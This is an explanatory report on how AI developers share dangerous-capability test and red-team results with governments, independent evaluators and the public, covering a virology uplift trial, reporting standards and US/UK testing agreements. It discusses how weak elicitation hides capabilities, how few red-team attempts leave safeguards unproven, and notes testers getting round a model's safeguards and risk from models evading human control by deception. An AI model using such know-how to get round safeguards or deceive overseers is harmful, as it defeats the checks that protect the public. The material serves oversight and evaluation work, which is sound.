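# Sharing AI Safety Test Results with Governments and Independent Reviewers

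## What safety test results are and who gets to see them

AI companies test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop misuse. The companies run most of these tests themselves and hold most of the results. Since 2023 they have shared some of this material with governments, independent reviewers, academics and the public, at first by choice and now partly because laws in the European Union, California and New York require it. Recipients get anything from full records of individual tests to a one-sentence summary.

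A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A *capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something dangerous, and *red-teaming* means trying to make a model misbehave or to defeat its safeguards in order to find weaknesses. Both depend on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into drawing out the best a model can do, through better prompts, extra tools, repeated attempts or further training. If testers put in too little effort, a dangerous model can look harmless. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says the institute's testers had "a long way to go" before they could claim to draw out as much capability as a well-motivated attacker might.

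### From transcript to system card

One common test measures whether a model helps a novice with a dangerous biology task. OpenAI calls this danger "novice uplift", and Fortune (2025) reported the company's concern that, without further safeguards, its models would soon be capable of it. Testers usually give one group the model and another group only existing tools, such as internet search, and compare how well they do.

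Anthropic ran a trial of this kind on its model Claude Mythos Preview and described it in April 2026 in the model's *system card*, the public document that summarises a model's tests and safeguards. PhD-level biologists with no background in bioweapons or defence each had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Twelve worked with a version of Mythos Preview without its safeguards, ten with the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six with the internet alone. Anthropic also ran the new model five times without a human. Graders marked every protocol against a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

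The fullest record of such a trial is its *transcripts*, which contain everything the model was asked, wrote and did. Twenty-two people using a model for up to 16 hours each can generate about 350 hours of interaction. Only a transcript shows why a protocol failed. The model may have given a wrong step, or the participant may have ignored a correct one. In the second case, a slightly better user would have succeeded, so the model is more dangerous than its score indicates.

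People can also use transcripts to answer questions that nobody thought of at the time. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that contractors had been talking to its models while its biological-weapons filters were off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the problem could be traced later only with the raw transcripts. Anthropic had another model read them, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. After setting aside those from Anthropic's own teams and from deliberate red-teaming, staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

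*Scores* reduce a trial to a few numbers. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic had set a mean below 1.8 as the threshold for notable capability, so the model fell well short. The average doesn't show which of the 18 failures people made. If nearly everyone failed at the same four points, the model lacks some specific knowledge that one specialist could supply. If the failures were scattered, several people comparing drafts might fix most of them. Scores are also misleading when conditions change between trials. In an earlier trial, people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, better than those using its successor, Opus 4.6, but they had four days to use their 16 hours and the later groups had three.

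*Red-team findings* are the opinions of specialists who probe the model directly. More than a dozen tested Mythos Preview and rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning specific, actionable information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave a 3 and nobody gave a 4. Several thought the model helped most where the user knew least, though one cautioned that people may simply fail to spot errors outside their own field. The card reports that caution, but the median rating doesn't reflect it.

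Staff use all this to form *internal judgements*. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people "with basic technical backgrounds", for example an undergraduate science degree. Nobody at that level took part in the virology trial, so staff have to judge how the results from PhD biologists would apply to undergraduates, and the company wrote that it is hard to be confident whether the model passes the threshold. Anthropic also relies on judgement more than it used to, because Mythos Preview reached the top of many of its most objective tests, and the company had to rely on noisy trends and its own staff's impressions.

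The company presents its final risk argument in a *risk report*, which gives evidence that the risk from its models is at a stated level. In one of Anthropic's risk reports, the chapter on novel biological and chemical weapons covers the threat, then what the models can do, the company's mitigations, and an overall assessment. The result of a biology test is one of several premises in this kind of argument. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic put the catastrophic risk from known weapons at "very low but not negligible", based more on filters and access controls than on any lack of ability in the model.

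The public system card has about a page on the virology trial and, in its overview of biology results, a clause noting "improved performance". The paragraph with the verdict on people with basic training does not mention the trial. Anthropic omitted tests that an earlier model had already maxed out, and two more that it had replaced or come to distrust. It disclosed the omissions and said that these tests had mattered little before, which readers have to take on trust. In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anyone deciding whether to rely on that verdict would want to know how close it was and whether anyone at Anthropic disagreed.

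Published research gives outsiders much more information. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned novices in a physical laboratory to work with or without AI models. Access to models did not improve the main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, but so few people in either group finished that this result is not very informative. Novices with models did get further through the protocols. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that a written protocol may be a poor proxy for success in the laboratory (Anthropic makes a similar caveat about its own trial). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) likewise reports that ten participants had no science background and 47 had one, so readers can see how small the first group was.

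### Results, access and reasons

"Sharing safety tests" can mean that a company hands over its results. It can also mean that the company gives outsiders access to the model so they can run their own tests, which is called *pre-deployment testing* when it happens before release. Or it can mean that the company explains why it decided to release the model.

A company can do any one of these without the others. Testers who have access to the model but haven't seen the company's results repeat work, and may never learn what its best elicitation produced. Someone who sees only the results has to trust that the company tried hard enough. A company can also explain a decision without providing access or results. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it said it had switched on stronger safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with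 basic science training develop weapons. That explanation is clear even without test scores.

Even careful researchers can treat giving a government access to a model as the same thing as sharing test results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on a set of promises that included sharing information with government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for that promise, based on agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre) direct access to their models. The score does not show whether either company also shared the results of its own tests.

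Evaluations do not always change what a company does or releases, according to 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024). An outsider with every transcript of the virology trial would still not know whether anyone had acted on the results.

### Four audiences

Only governments can compare test results with secret intelligence about who is trying to build weapons and, where the law allows, order a company to act. An *external reviewer*, a person or body outside the company that assesses its tests or its risk report, often sees confidential material and then publishes an opinion. Academics want enough of the method and data to repeat a test or dispute it. The public gets whatever the company chooses or is required to publish.

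Sharing results with one of these audiences does little to inform the others. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) opens with a notice that the internal version contains more detail on proprietary matters, information that could help attackers, and unfinished analyses. A *redaction* is the removal of a passage from one version of a document, and it is *material* if the passage bears on the conclusion. Readers of the public version usually cannot tell whether the redactions are material.

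An external reviewer can partly close this gap. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used non-public material to review the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that deals with AI automating research. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk as very low, but METR found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. On another occasion, METR and an internal Anthropic team both saw evidence beyond the published report. According to Anthropic, they agreed with the risk assessment but doubted some of the argument. In both cases, the public can learn what the reviewers concluded but cannot retrace their reasoning. Their conclusions are still useful if the public knows who the reviewers are and what they saw. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risk, for example, discloses which versions of a model it could use and who funded the work, and says publicly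 when it considers its access insufficient.

Sharing with governments can be even less visible. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had made public, and noted that a company may lack the authority to reveal what it has told a government, so a company could tell officials everything and still score zero. Academics are perhaps the worst served, at least in biology, because to repeat the virology trial they would need the rubric and the graded protocols, which are also what an attacker would most want.

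### Where the idea came from

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises, including to have both staff and outsiders red-team major new models, to "work toward" sharing information with other companies and governments, and to publish reports on what the models could do. The reports had to cover tests of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". To share information with governments, companies had only to join a forum and engage with officials "as appropriate". The text doesn't require them to give any particular test result to a government, and no one was assigned to check whether they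 kept their promises. Wang and colleagues later gave the companies an average score of 52% for meeting the commitments, based on public evidence available at the end of 2024.

Four months after companies promised at the White House to say more about their own tests, ten countries and the European Union met the leading companies at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders test frontier models, both before and after release. Governments also planned to share the results with other countries where a company would deploy the model, if they could do so safely. The UK government's press release presented this as a move away from leaving the safety of such models solely to the companies.

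*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) turns these intentions into a scheme. At the time, Executive Order 14110 already required some developers to report red-team results to the US government. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, which would itself have to report under the scheme. Developers would document three kinds of information, one for governments only and two for a wider group.

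| Information | Examples from biology | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Biology data used in training; intended users | Governments only |
| Risks and harms | Methods and results of tests for dangerous abilities; who took part; gains over non-AI methods | Governments, other developers, outside experts |
| Mitigations | Data left out of training; monitoring of users; emergency plans | Governments, other developers, outside experts |

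Officials who receive a report can consult specialists, ask the developer for more information, run or request further tests, or recommend changes to the rules. Other developers check their own models for the same danger and update their safeguards. Experts in universities and civil society advise officials and developers. A developer receives reports only if it contributes them, so that none benefits from others' reports without sharing its own. The general public does not receive the reports.

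Under the scheme, results of tests for biological risk would go to competitors and outside experts, but the biology appendix reserves evaluations of general biological skill, including laboratory know-how, for governments. The virology trial, in which biologists write a protocol, arguably falls into both categories. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap and do not try to draw a precise line between them.

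The most straightforward reason for such a scheme is early warning. If one company finds that its model can do something new and dangerous, its competitors can look for the same thing before somebody exploits it, and national security officials can prepare. Reporting would also let outsiders check what companies claim about their models, which Kolt and colleagues expect to push the less cautious developers into spending more on safety. They also argue that reporting would inform regulation. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address general-purpose models, and they take this as a sign of how little information lawmakers had. They left open whether reporting should be voluntary or compulsory. Two years later, in a policy framework of June 2026, Anthropic itself proposed making testing, outside evaluation and disclosure of results mandatory.

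A leaked report on a dangerous ability could help an attacker or reveal commercial details that a rival could exploit. Kolt and colleagues would limit the damage by giving the most sensitive material to the fewest people and by removing the developer's name from some reports. Removing the name looks like a weak remedy. They concede that readers might infer the developer from the tests, which seems likely because there are so few frontier developers.

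Reporting also burdens the companies that write the reports and the governments that need staff who can understand them. A more serious problem is that a legal duty to disclose results could discourage companies from testing rigorously, since a company that never looks for problems has none to report. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that report and penalties for those that misreport. Neither measure fully addresses a company that picks an easy test and reports the result honestly.

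Test results can also give false reassurance. UK AISI considers the science too young for independent tests to certify that a model is safe, and the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that companies can choose the tests that suit them. Even honest results can mislead. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reported that late in its testing it had discovered oversights that put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do. An official who had received the results a few weeks earlier would have faced the same risk.

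## Writing a test report that an outsider can check

Almost nobody outside an AI company can rerun its tests, so outsiders mostly have to judge them from the company's report. Small omissions can make that impossible. For example, a score of 59% on a virology test could be alarming or reassuring, depending on how many questions there were, whether they were multiple choice, and what virologists score on the same test.

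In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a standard for what companies should disclose about chemical and biological *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline for comparison, and the interpretation of the results. Each criterion has a minimum version, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth one point. The team, some of whom work at METR and SecureBio, took comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. One of their precedents was CONSORT, the guidelines for reporting clinical trials.

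STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a company could get full marks for accurately describing a useless test, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. Such a report would still help readers, because they would know that the test was useless.

### What the report must state

The report should first describe the threat: who the attacker is, what they are trying to make, and which model ability would help them. STREAM's sample text describes a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, whose main obstacle to making a dangerous pathogen is laboratory technique. A reader can then see why a test of laboratory troubleshooting is relevant and a test of designing new toxins mostly isn't. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* says evaluators should also state what kind of user a test represents, such as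 a typical user, a specialist or someone malicious.

The report should also identify the exact version of the model tested. An early version may be weaker than the one the public gets, and STREAM requires a company that tested only an earlier version to estimate the difference. The report should list the safeguards that were active during testing. Ideally, a company tests the model both without safeguards, to show what an attacker could get by breaking them, and with safeguards, to show how much they help. Neither test can replace the other. In one OpenAI system card, the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests than the version without, possibly because the training that removes safeguards also damages the model. The report should cover refusals too, because if a model declined a third of the questions and the graders marked those as wrong, the low score is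 a poor measure of the model's knowledge.

Readers then need the number of questions, how the company chose them if it used only part of a longer test, and the form of the answers. The form can hide a real change in ability. In OpenAI's system card for its model o3, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one answer from a list. SecureBio later ran both models on a harder version, in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, use this case to argue that companies should explain what their choice of format may do to the result. (In fairness to OpenAI, SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 card came out.)

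The report should include at least one example question with an answer, and state whether the question is typical of the test. This matters most for private benchmarks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 describes a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons and the steps involved in weaponisation. Reed and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from that description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project. A company can black out the name of the pathogen and still show how hard the question is.

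For elicitation, the report should give the prompts, the tools, any extra training, the limits on time and length, and any *scaffolding*, which is software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and try again. McCaslin and colleagues use invented results to show how much these choices can matter. Their imaginary model scores 47% under standard conditions, 53% with better scaffolding, and 64% when it also gets more resources and is scored on the best of five answers. If a company published only the 47%, the figure would be accurate, but no serious attacker would use the model under those conditions. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, adds that evaluators should record each change to the setup, the reason for it, and its effect on the results.

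Under STREAM, companies normally report the average score, the best score and the number of runs. The average describes typical behaviour, but one complete answer to a weapons question may be all an attacker needs. The best score also tends to rise with the number of runs, so readers need that number to interpret it.

Grading involves a lot of judgement. If people graded the answers, the report should state how many graders there were, their qualifications, how often they agreed, and whether they knew which answers came from a model. If a model graded the answers, the report should identify the model, include its instructions, and state whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts. Researchers have found that automated graders favour answers from their own model family, so a company that uses a close relative of its model as the grader should explain why the marks can be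 trusted.

A human baseline helps readers interpret a score, provided that the report states who the humans were and whether they took the same test as the model. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell just that it was somewhat better than its predecessors. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Their comparison was flawed on the virology test, as they disclose, because the experts had taken a harder version than the model. This illustrates why STREAM requires companies to report differences between the human test and the model's.

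Finally, the report should state what result would have changed the decision, and whether the company settled this before it ran the test. In STREAM's sample text, a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting ability, but a higher score is only minor evidence that it has the ability, and calls for more testing. In many tests, one result is stronger evidence than the other, and readers who don't know this will read too much into a pass or a fail. Anthropic's threshold of 1.8 critical failures in the Mythos Preview virology trial specifies what would have changed the conclusion of one test. STREAM also requires this for the overall conclusion, and asks how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether there were notable disagreements. Anthropic's "much less clear" verdict on Mythos 5 raises these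 questions.

### Fifty failed attacks

Finally, a report needs to state how uncertain its results are. Suppose a company reports that testers tried 50 times to get past a model's safeguards and failed every time.

If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts fails every time with probability 0.942²⁰, or about 0.30, and so has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

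The 70% is the pessimistic end of the range, and the true success rate per attempt could be zero. If it were 1%, testers would see 50 straight failures about 60% of the time, and an attacker with 20 tries would succeed about 18% of the time. Fifty attempts are too few to tell good safeguards from mediocre ones, so the result does not show that the safeguards are weak. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 20 tries has less than a 5% chance of success, the company would need roughly 1,170 attempts with no successes.

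All of this assumes many details about the test that "0 out of 50" leaves out. The table shows how the interpretation of this result changes as a fuller report adds one detail at a time.

| What the fuller report reveals | Upper bound per attempt | Attacker's chance of success at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 independent attempts, all graded correctly | 5.8% | 70% in 20 tries |
| Ten prompts, each run five times with the same outcome every time | 26% | Over 99% in 20 tries |
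| A grader who misses half of the successes | 11.6% | 92% in 20 tries |
| The company blocks the attacker after three tries | 5.8% | 16% in three tries |
| 500 independent attempts instead of 50 | 0.6% | 11% in 20 tries |

Even the phrase "95% upper bound" needs explaining, because software that calculates a two-sided 95% interval will give an upper limit of 7.1% for the same data.

Other missing details are harder to put in a table. If the testers were contractors with an hour each, then 5.8% is a bound on what contractors can do in an hour, and it doesn't apply to an expert with a month. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their twentieth try is likely to be better than their first. The company may have run an earlier round in which the testers did get through, fixed that particular hole, and reported only the second round. The result also depends on what counted as a success.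 If getting half a recipe counted as a failure, an attacker could perhaps still piece together a whole one from two attempts.

Neither STREAM's first version nor the government institutes' guidance covers red-teaming. Most of the items also apply to red-teaming (number of attempts, elicitation, grading, safeguards), but a company that wants to report red-team results well currently has to adapt a checklist meant for something else.

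### Who ran the test, and on what terms

A report can contain every technical detail and still mislead if the company chose a friendly tester or gave the tester two days. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that reports also cover this context. An audit card has six kinds of information:

- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and for what purpose
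- how they did it
- what access to the model, time, computing power and money they had
- how they were chosen and paid, which Staufer and colleagues call integrity
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can get errors corrected

For all six, evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The card can be a section of an existing system card rather than a separate document.

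Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025, giving each component 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The average was 0.86. Reports did reasonably well on what the evaluators tested (1.25) and how (1.15), but badly on access (0.35) and worst on integrity (0.15). Only three of the 20 contained any information on how the evaluators were chosen or paid, and all three came from developers. The seven reports by outside testers (METR, UK AISI and the non-profit Apollo Research) all scored zero on that item, even though the independence of outside testers is much of the reason to listen to them. Readers had no way to check for conflicts of interest, though the scores don't show that anyone had one.

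Evaluators have since written their own standard, AEF-1. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, promised a new standard for independent evaluations in its public launch notice (Transluce, *AI Evaluator Forum*). AEF-1 covers independence, access and transparency, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). METR's staff contributed to it, as they did to STREAM.

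SecureBio, which helped to develop AEF-1, has published what it does to comply. It asks developers for a version of the model as close as possible to the one they will release, and for versions without safety filters or safety training. It accepts payment for some assessments, but the payment never depends on the results. No developer may have financial or organisational control over its work. SecureBio chooses the methods and controls the analysis. The developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but cannot cut unfavourable findings.

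SecureBio goes beyond the standard by keeping a separate set of test questions that it shares with nobody and comparing a model's scores on these with its scores on the others. A model that does much better on the circulated questions may have seen them in training.

These are good rules, and a company hiring an evaluator could reasonably copy them into the contract. But SecureBio is describing its own compliance with a standard it helped write, so readers still have to trust its account.

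### How complete published reports are

Reed and two colleagues, who had all worked on STREAM, assessed three system cards from spring 2025 against it: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. STREAM did not exist when the companies wrote these cards, so the comparison measures ordinary practice, not compliance. For most of the tests, two analysts separately scored each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Only one analyst made the first pass over the Gemini card. All three authors then settled disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote, and sent their judgements to the companies for comment before finalising them.

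The 28 criteria come to 23 if alternatives, such as human and automated grading, count as one. At least one card fully met eight of these, and at least one partly met another eight. No card met the remaining seven, even partly. Individual tests did much worse than the cards did together. The best-reported test in the o3 card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and another test in the same card met 8 of 22. The best in the Opus 4 card met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini card met 5 of 19.

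Google's card included confidence intervals for its virology result but no human baseline, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards included the human baseline but no confidence intervals. Each company could have fixed its omission by following a competitor's example or, in some cases, by copying a number from the benchmark's paper.

The gaps that all three shared are more worrying. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which the company would have reached a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may fear helping attackers or competitors, and propose that they show the sensitive details to an independent party who then vouches for them publicly. That arrangement works for prompts and jailbreaks. Fear of helping attackers is a weaker reason for leaving out the conditions, since "we would have decided differently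 if the model had beaten experts on these four tests" would not help an attacker. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests and OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally, but neither stated publicly how results on several tests would have combined to produce a higher risk rating.

This study covers only three documents, and Reed and colleagues expect reasonable people to disagree with some of their scores. It is also more than a year old, and they had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. However, they chose these three documents for being among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no card for their flagship model, or one with too little on chemical and biological tests to be worth comparing.

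The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader measure of openness, is also discouraging. A Stanford-led academic team compiles it, scoring developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may come from changes in the questions and the companies covered, so it doesn't necessarily mean that any given company became more secretive. The index also covers much more than safety tests, so a company could score well with a mediocre account of its biology results.

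Reports can also come too late for some readers. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a short first card for it in April; the card that Reed and colleagues scored dates from 27 June. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a system card and published one in August. A late card still helps researchers, but anyone who wanted to know whether the model was safe to adopt, or to object to its release, needed the information on the day it came out.

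### Official formats

Official guidance is being published piecemeal, and much of it is still in draft. In the United States it comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, on how to choose benchmarks, run them, and analyse and report the results. The guidance is voluntary and aimed mainly at technical staff. In a comment on the draft, researchers at Princeton University argued that evaluators should set out to measure reliability as well as accuracy. A model that always answers the same half of the questions correctly and a model that answers each question correctly half the time both score 50%. An attacker who can try repeatedly would get much more out of the second model.

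A companion publication from NIST, AI 800-3, describes a statistical method for putting error bars on benchmark scores. NIST tested the method on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

The government institutes' July 2026 guidance for outside evaluators builds on AI 800-2 and covers how to run automated tests that someone else has already designed. It does not cover red-teaming, trials of what people can do with a model's help, tests of how a model tends to behave, or how to interpret results.

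*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), also published in July, contains NIST's draft templates for describing datasets and models to the public. NIST plans to submit the final version to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in the AI subcommittee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Work on an international standard would begin only if INCITS/AI proposed the document and the subcommittee accepted it, and NIST would be one of many participants in both decisions. The draft defines a model as its architecture and parameters alone, which excludes the filters that a company puts around it. NIST's reasons are sensible, since documentation of whole systems is less mature and NIST found no principled way to include some components and not others. But such filters were a large part of Anthropic's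 case for Mythos Preview. A company could fill in the template perfectly and still leave out the main reason for believing that its product is safe.

The newest piece addresses trials like Anthropic's virology study. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released on 24 November, invites comments until 22 February on a first draft of guidance for measuring uplift. ("SI" is presumably "super intelligence", the heading under which NIST's website now lists the subject.)

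Since February 2025, companies have been able to use a reporting framework run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They answer a common questionnaire about how they apply the G7's voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI, and the OECD publishes the answers. The questions cover a company's general practices, such as how it identifies risks and whether it uses outside testers. The answers are useful for comparing companies, but they do not report a particular model's test results. The model report that the EU requires by law is a separate document.

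### Whether one format can work

The obvious wish is for a single form that every company fills in. There are several reasons why nobody has produced one.

One problem with a fixed reporting form is that tests go out of date. Once the best models all score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. A form that required particular benchmarks would soon have this problem. The kind of test changes too. OpenAI observes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and judged their answers to questions, whereas current models use tools and work through many steps. A requirement to state the number of questions is hard to apply to a test in which the model spends two days breaking into a simulated network. STREAM accepts the number of subtasks instead, but its first version is mainly for question-and-answer tests.

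Companies also set different thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, while another company might be concerned about a different attacker or a larger improvement in the attacker's abilities. Two companies could therefore get identical scores and correctly report opposite conclusions. According to UK AISI, the international network of institutes has left open how flexible a template for outside evaluators should be.

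STREAM can also encourage box-ticking, because stating the number of questions earns as many points as stating what evidence would have overturned the conclusion. A company that wanted a respectable score could collect the easy points and leave out anything that might embarrass somebody, and a busy official might look only at the total. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking for specifics. For instance, a report has to give the expertise of the people who wrote the answer key, where a vaguer standard might ask only "how the test was developed". This helps, but a motivated company can still give specific details that are irrelevant.

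Most of these objections apply more to standard tests and thresholds than to standard reporting. STREAM lets each company choose its own benchmark and threshold, but requires it to state both and to say whether a given score could rule out a danger. A company whose test is no longer informative can comply by reporting that. Differences between thresholds also cause fewer problems when the thresholds are published, because an official can then apply her own.

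The objection that a standard would lead to box-ticking is stronger, but without a standard, omissions are harder to spot. When Google left the human baseline out of its card, readers could learn that one existed only from the literature or, later, from Reed and colleagues. A standard would turn the omission into a blank entry that any journalist could find and the company would have to explain. Meeting a standard also need not take much work. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences, and NIST reports that many of those it consulted, most notably in industry, expect standard documentation to save time and effort. A common minimum, revised as tests change and with room for companies to add to it, seems likely to make reports considerably easier to check.

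## Giving results and models to government testers in the United States and Britain

A company can give a government its own test results for a model, or let officials test the model themselves. Both are voluntary in Britain and at the federal level in the United States, although the EU, California and New York now require some reports by law. The US government had a compulsory scheme from October 2023 until January 2025. It keeps much of the content of its current voluntary arrangements secret.

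### How a handover works

The main testing bodies are CAISI and UK AISI, and each makes a separate agreement with each company. Before a release, the company gives the testers access to the model, and often to a second version with weaker safeguards. The testers run their evaluations and send the company their findings. The company then decides what to fix, when to release the model, and how much of the findings to describe in its system card.

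In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order creating another American arrangement, which gives security agencies early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. The table compares the three arrangements.

| | CAISI agreements | June 2026 executive order | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agrees | CAISI and each company | The developer and several federal offices | UK AISI and each company |
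| What officials get | Models, including versions with weaker safeguards | Models above a secret threshold | Models and, in some cases, details of safeguards |
| When | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get the model | Usually before release |
| What they test | National security risks, including cyber, biological and chemical | Advanced cyber abilities | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, safeguards, autonomy |
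| Who sees the findings | The company and government; some reached the public until June 2026 | Government, and developers "as appropriate" | The company and some agencies; the public sees a selection |
| Power to delay a release | None | None | None |

The US government has delayed releases anyway, in one case by using export controls.

Giving officials test results usually saves them time compared with giving them only the model. Anthropic needed 28 biologists for its virology trial. Officials with only the model would have to recruit their own biologists, and could perhaps run one such trial in a month. If they had the graded protocols and transcripts from Anthropic's trial, they could start by examining why people had failed. Anthropic has also had longer than anyone else to learn how to get the best performance from its model.

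When a company shares only its results, officials see only what it chose to test. With access to the model itself, they can investigate questions that the company didn't think of or preferred to avoid. They can also run the same test on several companies' models, which avoids having to compare results that use different formats and thresholds. And they can use tasks based on secret intelligence, which they could never give to a company.

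Government testers can still miss an ability through poor elicitation, but they can guard against this if they get both the model and the company's results. On the first day they would ask for the company's prompts, tools and scores, and rerun a few of its tests. If their scores are much lower than the company's, their elicitation is poor and they should improve it before running anything else, while much higher scores mean the company has underestimated its model. After this check, they can spend the remaining time on tests that only a government can run.

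Public descriptions of the American agreements concern access to models. Whether companies must hand over their own results as well is unclear.

### The compulsory scheme of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was the only federal scheme that required companies to share results. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a general model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts to make or use weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if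 the company had put safeguards on it.

The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry, and demand information from it, for national defence. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of their red-team tests. Until the Commerce Department could set its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA.

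A compute threshold is crude because a well-designed small model can be more dangerous than a poorly designed large one. Its advantage is that a company knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, but can't know what the model can do until someone tests it. The order left the standard for red-teaming to guidance that NIST had not yet written, so at first a company that did little testing would have had few results to report.

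In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have put the duty to report on a quarterly schedule, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), which ended the duty to report.

### Voluntary testing by CAISI

The testing agreements continued after the change of president. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, had signed the first two in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave it access to "major new models" before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier companies.

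The institute still published some results. In November 2024 it released a joint report with UK AISI on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to the report, the American testers got round the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

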